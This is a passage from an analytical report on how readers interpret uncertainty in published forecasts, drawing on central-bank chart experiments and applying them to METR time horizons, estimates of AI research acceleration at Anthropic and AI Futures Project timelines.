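McMahon and colleagues also asked participants for a range that would "almost certainly" contain inflation. Most gave a range narrower than the one containing the middle half of past inflation figures. The payments rewarded narrow ranges, which may explain part of this. A fan covering 90% of outcomes widened the average range from about 1.0 to 1.1 percentage points. If inflation followed a bell curve with the same middle half as the past figures, a 90% range would have been about three points wide, so the fan corrected only a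 small part of the mistake. A fan covering 70% made even less difference.

### Dots, bands and cones

McMahon and colleagues had first compared six ways of showing an inflation forecast, with 300 members of the British public and 75 experts. The "speedometer" was a dial with probabilities written around it, and the box-and-whisker plot had a box for the middle half of outcomes and thin lines for the rest. These are their estimates for the public:

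| Format | Ease of reading (1 to 7) | Uncertainty seen (1 to 5) | Correctly worked out a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single numbers | 5.2 | 2.2 | Chart gives none |
| Fan chart | 4.4 | 2.7 | 50% |
| Dot plot | 4.2 | 2.2 | Chart gives none |
| 99% range | 4.0 | 2.7 | 17% |
| Box-and-whisker plot | 3.9 | 2.6 | 42% |
| Speedometer | 3.5 | 2.5 | 42% |

About 80% of the public could find the most likely value in every format, so the bands did not hide the central forecast. But half could not work out a probability from the fan chart, even with the meaning of its bands written above it, whereas about 80% of experts could.

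Half of the public realised that they couldn't judge the uncertainty from single numbers. The rest thought the forecast was fairly certain.

The dot plot had nine dots for each date, one for each imaginary expert's most likely outcome. People saw as little uncertainty in it as in a chart of single numbers. More than three-quarters of the public gave a probability when asked how likely inflation was to fall in a given range, although neither chart contained that information. Some experts misjudged the dot plot too. This is the best experimental evidence on how the public interprets published disagreement, and it suggests that a chart of AI experts' estimates would make the future look more certain than the experts think it is.

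Some readers also mistake an uncertainty band for the spread of actual values. The psychologist Susan Joslyn and her colleagues gave people temperature forecasts with an error range, and some took its two ends for the day's high and low. They made this mistake much more often when the range was a picture than when it was only text. If an estimate put the AI speedup for programmers at a factor of 1.5, with a range from 1.2 to 1.9, a reader making the same mistake would think that individual programmers' gains run from 20% to 90%.

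The hurricane cone causes a similar problem. The US National Hurricane Center draws it on maps to show where the centre of a storm will probably go, and bases its width on past forecast errors. The cone widens with time because errors grow the further ahead the forecast looks. Ian Ruginski and colleagues found that people who saw the cone were more likely to believe the storm would grow than people who saw a set of possible tracks. Other people assume they are safe outside the cone, although the centre of a storm leaves it fairly often and the damage spreads well beyond the centre.

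A fan chart widens for the same reason. Readers might take a widening fan around a forecast of AI progress as a prediction that progress will become more erratic or, if they notice only the upper edge, that it will speed up. McMahon and colleagues did not test whether readers do this.

### Trust and influence

In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that admitting uncertainty about a number only slightly reduced people's trust in the number and its source, a loss that publishers often worry about. In five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, they gave 5,780 people facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty. Their trust fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, such as a remark that the true figure could be higher or lower, and less when it was a numerical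 range.

Ana Galvão, James Mitchell and Johnny Runge tested how people respond to descriptions of the uncertainty in British GDP figures, which statisticians often revise. Ranges and other numerical descriptions of uncertainty made people less likely to take the published figure at face value, but did not reduce their trust in the data.

These findings need not contradict the laboratory results, in which bands made people follow the bank less closely, because people can trust a forecaster more while relying less on its central number. A reader may think better of a statistics office for admitting that growth of 0.4% might be 0.1% or 0.7%, and for the same reason stop quoting 0.4% as a fact. Rholes and Petersen count people as following the bank only if they stay within five basis points of its central number. If the standard is instead staying within the bank's band, nearly everyone in their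 groups met it, whether or not they could see the band.

The loss of influence was large among participants who were new to the Canadian laboratory and tiny in the British survey. McMahon and colleagues report that a survey of Canadian households by Olena Kostyshyna and Luba Petersen also found that single numbers move expectations more at first. Numerical ranges therefore seem to reduce a publisher's influence somewhat at first but reduce trust very little. Van der Bles and Galvão studied figures about the present or the past, which makes their results especially relevant to estimates of how much AI is speeding up research now. Neither team could observe what people thought of the source years later, after several revisions.

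### How far ahead households look

Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues (2023), in *Forward Guidance and Household Expectations*, surveyed more than 20,000 American consumers and gave them 22 pieces of information, assigned at random, about past, current and future inflation and interest rates. In a 2020 version of the study, they reported that information about this year's and next year's interest rates strongly affected people's expectations, but information about later years added nothing. They thought people had a limited capacity to collect and process information.

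The published version describes the effects of information about current and future rates as similar and offsetting. If people who hear about higher interest rates expect both more expensive mortgages and higher inflation, the real cost of borrowing they expect hardly changes. In both versions, guidance about distant years had little effect beyond what news about current rates would have had.

This is hard to reconcile with the Australian borrowers who remembered for more than a year that rates would not rise until 2024. They may have been a small minority with large loans to think about, and an average over thousands of people could easily miss such a group. They had also heard the date repeatedly, while the American consumers saw their information only once. People may be more likely to plan around a distant forecast if they hear it repeatedly, but testing this would take an experiment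 lasting months.

### Scenarios, small stakes and attention

Experiments on how people read scenarios lag behind the Bank of England's growing use of them. McMahon and colleagues wrote survey questions about charts that show a baseline forecast and a scenario, but left the topic out of their 2026 paper. In one question, they ask whether a scenario's outcomes will definitely occur if the event behind it happens, or are only the most likely result. A reader who chooses "definitely" mistakes a conditional forecast for a certainty. We do not yet know how many people make this mistake, or whether attaching a probability to the scenario would help.

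Laboratory participants also had little to lose. In Kryvtsov and Petersen's experiment, someone who missed all three forecasts by a percentage point lost about 37 Canadian cents that round. With so little at stake, some people will copy whatever is on the screen, while a household choosing a mortgage might check the forecast more carefully or ask a bank. Most participants in the laboratory economies were students, but this may matter less, because the public and the experts in the British survey ranked the chart formats in a similar order, although the experts understood them better.

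Attention is probably a bigger problem, because everyone in an experiment sees the chart, whereas the media rarely printed the Bank of England's fan charts. A fan chart can only reassure people who saw it before the forecast failed. If one reader in ten had seen it and the rest knew only the central number, the average benefit after the worst kind of miss would shrink from 25 basis points to 2.5.

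## How published estimates of AI progress have been read

Readers have mostly taken estimates of AI progress for settled facts, and seldom for promises. The evidence comes from headlines, blog posts, forum comments and forecasters' revisions of their own numbers. No known controlled study has compared how people read an AI estimate with and without its range, so these cases show which misreadings happen but not how often. Most of the cases come from people who follow AI closely enough to write about it.

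### How METR turns test results into a time horizon

METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. After timing skilled people on them, METR has an AI agent attempt each one, normally six times. When METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the best models nearly always succeeded at tasks that took people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time at tasks of more than about four hours. METR fits a logistic curve through results like these. If a person needs time $t$ for a task, the model's predicted chance of success is

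$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon. At $t = h$ the formula gives one half.

METR put the horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reported that METR predicted 80% success at a task length of only 25 minutes. Those figures imply a $b$ of about 0.81. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 94% chance of completing a five-minute task and a 23% chance of completing a ten-hour one.

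A model with a 50% chance of completing two-hour tasks may succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others, rather than having even odds on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current results and answers to common questions, reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks it always completed could safely delegate those.

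METR calculates the interval around the horizon with a method called bootstrapping. Its code draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, so that some tasks appear more than once and others not at all, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times, and the published interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. The interval measures how much the estimate depends on which tasks were in the set. It doesn't account for errors that affect the whole set, such as timing people who are slower than the experts a company would employ.

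### Why the intervals widened

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate is 2.7 times the lower end, and the upper end is 4.2 times the estimate. For earlier models, each end usually differed from the estimate by about a factor of two.

The cause was a shortage of hard tasks. Most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A curve is easy to place when a model succeeds at many tasks and fails at many others. When it succeeds at most of them, only a few failures determine where the curve falls, and a random draw that leaves out some of those failures can move the 50% point to a much longer task length. The many shorter tasks still constrain the lower end, so the interval widens mainly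 upwards.

The problem got worse with Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave the model's time horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, added that staff had often guessed how long the longest tasks take humans instead of measuring it. In May, METR stated on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

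METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the estimate for any single model. METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as known exactly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in those times and found that they could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. An error that doubles every horizon, for example, leaves the doubling time unchanged. Errors confined to the longest tasks would be more serious, because those tasks largely determine how fast recent models seem to be improving.

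### What readers made of the numbers

In January 2026 a main author on METR's original paper published a METR note on the method's limitations. The author wrote that many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support. The author had no idea whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

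A month later, METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the mood in the technology world had gone "from feverish to panicked". METR's first figure for the model was 14 and a half hours. In early March it corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the figure to about 12. The interval ran from 5 hours to 66, so neither the first figure nor the correction justified much excitement.

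The same story described AI as getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. That figure is the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete, and some doublings require more improvement than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks lasting between two and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

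People also mistake the horizon for the time an AI can work on its own, though AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would. Others assume that a two-hour horizon applies to every kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking, and the January note puts one model's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the chart often imply that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean this, because its tasks are tidier than most jobs and need no background knowledge of a particular workplace.

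Some readers have used the numbers more carefully but still relied on them heavily. When GPT-5's results came out in August 2025, one commenter in tdo's thread called the 25-minute figure strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario whose curve would have reached four hours by the end of the year. The test was sensible, and the commenter was right that no model would reach four hours in time. After METR updated its method in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, another forum post, converted the new trend into tenfold growth a year and inferred a median of three years to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual work. The post also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, which had not happened by November.

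Even specialists can overreact to a new result. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40. After the Opus 4.6 result in March, Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. By late November METR estimated the horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours, close to the middle of the forecast range. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough. But the March result was weak grounds for giving up on the forecast, because its interval was very wide.

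### The November 2026 update

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) addressed the shortage by adding much longer tasks. They estimate that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 27-hour horizon would reach 167 hours, a month of working time, in about September 2027. METR's original 2025 extrapolation gave 2030. Most of the difference comes from the shorter doubling time, which therefore matters far more for planning than whether today's horizon is 20 hours or 35.

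The team also tested work that a computer can't mark. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) put the contrast between work a computer can and can't mark in its headline, as did Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), for the Pakistani site Paktechstan.

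Both headlines conveyed the weakness in judgement, which suggests that a limitation gets reported when it is half of the story. Both left out the success rate. The model fails half the time on tasks that take 27 hours, or less than three and a half days at eight hours a day, but "can now finish" suggests that it is much more dependable.

### Speed-ups of different things

Direct estimates of how much AI is speeding up research are harder to interpret, because the published figures measure different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. METR researcher Kwa (2026) nevertheless calculated that if the new code was as good as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled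 what an Anthropic researcher gets done, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the speed and the value of their work, and their answers were much higher for speed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomised trial in which everyone spent eight hours making the same program run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

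| Figure | What is faster or larger | Compared with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 to 1.2 times | Programmers' speed | Working without AI | METR trial, probably too low |
| 1.4 to 2 times | Value of people's work | Working without AI | Survey |
| 3 times | People's speed | Working without AI | Same survey |
| 1.8 times | Human hours on one research task | Using an older model | Randomised trial |
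| 4 times | Coding at Anthropic | Working without AI | Staff survey, April 2026 |
| 8 times | Code merged per engineer | 2024 | Company records |
| About 2 times | Progress in Anthropic's models | March 2024 to October 2025 | METR's judgement |

The table includes speedup factors of 1.04 and 8, so people can quote a real figure whether they want to argue that AI has hardly changed research or that it has changed it a lot. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that METR thinks its lowest figure is too low because people who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part. A headline such as "AI speeds up research by a factor of X" tells readers almost nothing unless they know which row of the table the figure comes from.

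### A company's estimate next to its own threshold

Anthropic has made a pledge that depends on one of these figures. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities in its own models, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic crosses the threshold when its models are improving at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

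In May 2026 METR (2026), an outside organisation, reviewed the evidence on acceleration in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR added that its earlier research had shown that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that much of the other evidence was not public, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's account of it.

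Anthropic's public risk report that August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

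The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was accurate but misleading, because anyone who read it would have pictured something like 1.5, not 1.97. Without a threshold at two, Anthropic would have had little reason to describe 1.97 as below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

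### "About twice as fast"

METR staff then spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. On 5 November 2026 they published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

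Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's figures. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, it got 1.4. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. All these figures concerned well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far they applied to the wider world.

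Readers changed the estimate in small ways as they passed it on:

- An Associated Press story, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), summed it up as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. An estimate about scores on well-specified tasks had become one about AI development in general.
- Newsroom America described METR as claiming that AI might be accelerating progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. That gives AI the credit for all of the acceleration instead of most of it.
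- Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gave the range of 1.3 to 3 but labelled it a confidence interval, which makes a group's judgement sound like the output of a statistical procedure.

None of these is a serious error, and everyone kept the word "about" or something like it. The bigger changes came when people calculated with the number. Cotra did so the next day. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned that if the models were improving twice as fast, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Computing power for training had not sped up, so software had to make up the difference. Let $c$ be the share of ordinary progress that comes from more computing power. If overall progress speeds up by a factor $x$, software progress has to speed up by

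$$\frac{x - c}{1 - c}$$

With $x = 2$ and $c$ between a third and a half, this comes to between 2.5 and 3. Improving software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour is growing faster, the labour speed-up must be the square of the software speed-up. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra put the labour speed-up at roughly four to nine times, then raised it to perhaps ten because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about twelve.

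Cotra called the result very uncertain, and the range is indeed wide. Putting METR's 1.3 and 3 into the same formula and squaring the results gives a labour speed-up of between about 2 and 25. That range spans a factor of twelve, compared with 2.3 for METR's. Cotra's result matches the staff's own estimate, but this is weak support because METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on that kind of self-report.

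Cotra also read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, whereas the company had written in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's statistics are not enough to determine which is right. If the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is treated as a probability distribution centred on 1.9, the true ratio has about a 40% chance of being above two. The policy also uses a different baseline from METR's, so someone has to decide what "the best sustained rate" was before comparing anything with it.

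### How far forecasters moved

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts for AI that can replace the best human researchers forward to 2027, and named METR's assessment as the biggest single reason. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate and its guess of 80% to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives about the same answer.) Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

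One method used by Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figures, and gave a median of February 2027. That comes close to full pass-through, because it ignores the low probability the model gave to a speed-up this large. A forecaster who considered METR's figure of 1.7 very unlikely could reasonably conclude both that the model was wrong and that the figure was somewhat too high. Lifland and colleagues did write "if they're right", and they compared several simpler methods, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

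Mowshowitz hardly reacted to METR's estimate and was surprised that others did. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and people at AI companies had been saying for some time that progress was accelerating. A reader who already believed them would have learned little from METR. The size of a reader's reaction is therefore a poor guide to whether they took the estimate as fact, unless we also know what they expected beforehand.

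Few readers could check the estimate, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the remaining chart with different trend lines and found that a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted well. Mowshowitz noted that with public models alone one could even argue for a jump and no lasting change. The distinction matters for forecasts because the index rises by about 29 points a year at METR's new rate and by about 15 at the old rate.

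### Reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other companies published less dramatic figures in the same autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

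By that measure, OpenAI's agents had a time horizon of a little under three hours, two days before METR published a figure of up to 27 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made a similar comparison at an 80% success rate and found that estimates other people had extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

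The gap is real, but it doesn't make METR's chart wrong. METR measures self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, and has told readers for some time that AI does worse on messier work and when people judge the whole result. Naam's criticism applies more strongly to people who used the chart to predict what AI would do inside companies. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project relied on the chart to forecast when AI would take over coding.

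In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements can be true, although a reader might think they conflict. If the work is getting harder, AI could be doing a growing share of it while progress continues at the usual pace. A reader would be unlikely to infer this from either statement alone.

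### AI 2027 and the reported delay

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes vastly more capable than people by the end of the year. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for this (the mode), but their medians were later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031.

At the end of the year they released a new model, and in January 2026 several newspapers reported that the date had slipped. The *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the forecasters listed what had gone wrong:

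- The *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the authors had been confident about 2027.
- Those papers other than *Inc*, together with the *Independent* and the *Washington Post*, compared the old mode with the new model's output for median settings, or with a new median.
- The same four took the date displayed on the model's website for Kokotajlo's view, when it came from Lifland's settings.

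The actual delay was smaller. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, a shift of about two and a half years counting from the middle of 2028, or nearly three and a half counting from the middle of 2027. Lifland's median moved by three and a half years, to the beginning of 2035, but that change got much less attention.

The forecasters accepted some of the blame because they had not prominently displayed their old medians or their new mode. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. Australian borrowers had remembered 2024 and forgotten the conditions attached to it, and the forecasters had made anything but the year even harder to remember by putting it in the scenario's title. Headline writers also called the revised forecast a "delay", which suggests a missed schedule, although nobody had promised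 superintelligence in 2027.

### Forecasts that moved back again

The January stories were out of date within three months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought their dates forward in April, largely because METR's time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed. They did so again in August and November. These are Kokotajlo's medians:

| Published | Milestone | Median |
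|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 |

A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The Superhuman AI Researcher is the equivalent for research and should come later. A reader who remembered "November 2027" from August and saw "2027" in November would think nothing had changed, even though the forecast for the harder milestone had moved forward by about a year. The group had good reasons to change what it emphasised, but readers need the table to see how the forecast moved.

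The group also grades its old scenario, *AI 2027*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario described, and they later revised this to about 75%. In November the group announced that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These are different quantities, so the scenario can be too fast on one and too slow on the other. Readers asking whether *AI 2027* was "on track" could find support for either answer in the group's own posts.

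In August the group clarified that its forecasts were "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible", so they left out the chance that governments or companies would deliberately slow AI down. In November it repeated this assumption and, in the same post, called for an industry-wide pause. The forecast and the recommendation are consistent, just as a doctor can predict what will happen without treatment and then recommend treatment. But if governments did impose a pause, nobody could check the forecast.

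The condition is also easy to leave out. The group subtitled its November post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which omits the condition and shows little sign of doubt. In the text, the group gave only a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The subtitle dropped the uncertainty from the group's own forecast, as newspapers had done in January.

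### Expert panels

The August update also gave each author's range for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

If the table had only its middle column, it would be a small dot plot and, like the Federal Reserve's, would leave out each forecaster's uncertainty. The three medians lie within 26 months of each other, but Lifland's range covers 43 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagree much more about how late the milestone might come than about how early.

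Larger panels are more like the dot plot, because most readers see only the median answer. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) when AI would outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

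The panel's dates assume that the milestone will arrive this century. An expert might give that a 70% chance and think that, if it does arrive this century, it is equally likely to come before or after 2050. That expert gives the milestone a 35% chance of arriving by 2050. A reader who takes 2050 as the date by which the milestone will probably have arrived therefore overstates the expert's confidence.

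Only some of the gap between the panel's 2050 and the AI Futures Project's 2027 is disagreement. Some comes from the milestones, since replacing a company's AI researchers is a narrower achievement than outperforming professionals in every desk job. The panel also answered about six months before METR's assessment of Anthropic. If its members would have reacted as strongly as the AI Futures Project did, their published medians are now out of date, as a dot plot is after a bad inflation report.

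### Dates from companies that partly control the outcome

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI systems", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* treats this as the only official AGI forecast from an AI company, tries to pin down what would count as the forecast coming true, and gives reasons for doubting the date. It reads the statement as an uncertain forecast rather than a commitment, even though Anthropic was building these systems itself.

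OpenAI's dates are closer to promises because it presents them as goals. In September 2026, two months before it published its agents' success rates, it announced in a separate post, *Research acceleration*, that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", though OpenAI itself decides what counts as one. The post also set a goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI only partly controls whether it meets that date.

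Such a claim is hard for outsiders to check. A month after OpenAI announced its intern, its agents were completing fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. A human intern might do no better, so the claim could be fair. By contrast, when the Bank of England set a 7% threshold for unemployment, the statistics office published the figure, so everyone could see when it fell below 7%. If OpenAI announces an automated researcher in March 2028, readers will need a definition written beforehand to know whether it has met its target or changed it.

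## Designing a published estimate of AI acceleration

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple model, with three inputs, of when AI will take over coding at the leading AI company. Plausible values for two of the inputs give dates from about May 2027 to around the end of 2030. A monitor could publish that range as a fan chart, a dot plot, a set of scenarios or a statement of what would change the estimate. The format affects which part of the range readers remember.

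### From today's uplift to a date

An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the model works with the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. It assumes that the gain doubles at a steady pace until AI fully automates coding, which is the group's Automated Coder milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling of the gain every five months, and full automation at an uplift of 20. If $u_0$ is today's uplift, $U$ the uplift at full automation and $d$ the doubling time, the wait is

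$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u_0-1} = 5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 5 \times 4.25 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives quite different answers:

| Change to the inputs | Months to full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| The gain doubles every 8 months | 34 |
| Uplift is now 1.2 | 33 |
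| Uplift is now 4 | 13 |
| Full automation comes at 32 instead of 20 | 25 |

The 1.2 is the top of the range from METR's trial with programmers, and the 4 comes from Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026. In Anthropic's surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Part of that rise came from one unusually strong model, Mythos, and the forecasters corrected for it to get a doubling time of 3.5 months. Eight months is a slower case for comparison. The wait is nine months with an uplift of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, and 53 months with an uplift of 1.2 and a doubling time of eight months.

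Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always report twice the true gain, the doubling time is still right, but the true date is one doubling, or five months, later. If they exaggerate more in each survey, the doubling time is also wrong, and the error in the date grows with each remaining doubling.

Kokotajlo's own median was November 2027, six months earlier than this calculation gives. He also used a fuller model, in which doubling times get shorter as AI takes over more of the work, and other methods that gave similar dates.

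### Drawing the fan

To draw a fan, a monitor has to put probabilities on the inputs. Suppose it sees an 80% chance that uplift is now between 1.33 and 4, and an 80% chance that the gain will double between 1.5 and 3.3 times a year. That corresponds to doubling times from eight months down to about 3.6. Suppose also that the two inputs are independent and follow bell curves when the gain is counted in doublings. After $T$ years, the uplift $u_T$ then satisfies

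$$\log_2(u_T - 1) \sim N\big(2.4\,T,\;\; 1.24^2 + 0.70^2\,T^2\big)$$

The 2.4 is the number of five-month doublings in a year. The 1.24 is the standard deviation of today's gain, in doublings, and the 0.70 is the standard deviation of the yearly growth. This gives the following fan:

| Months ahead | 10% chance of less than | Median uplift | 10% chance of more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
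| 6 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 20 |
| 18 | 3.9 | 13 | Beyond full automation |
| 24 | 6.3 | Beyond full automation | Beyond full automation |

The fan is already wide at month zero because today's uplift is uncertain. That uncertainty still accounts for about three-quarters of the variance in the forecast a year ahead. Uncertainty about growth becomes the larger source of variance only after about 21 months, so for the next year or so a monitor would improve its forecast more by measuring current uplift better than by studying the trend.

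The mode, median and mean of this forecast are far apart, at 3.0, 6.3 and 9.6 for uplift a year ahead. The gain is as likely to be half its median as double it, but doubling adds more than halving takes away, which pulls the mean above the median.

The chance that uplift has reached 20 within $T$ years is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{2.4\,T - 4.25}{\sqrt{1.24^2 + 0.70^2\,T^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. This comes to 10% within one year, 62% within two and 89% within three. The most likely date is about 18 months away and the median 21. The mean is about 24, leaving out the rare cases in which growth almost stops. Three newspapers could report February, May and August 2028 from the same forecast and all be right. A publisher that always led with the mode would also give mixed signals, because the mode is the lowest of the three figures for uplift but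 the earliest of the three dates.

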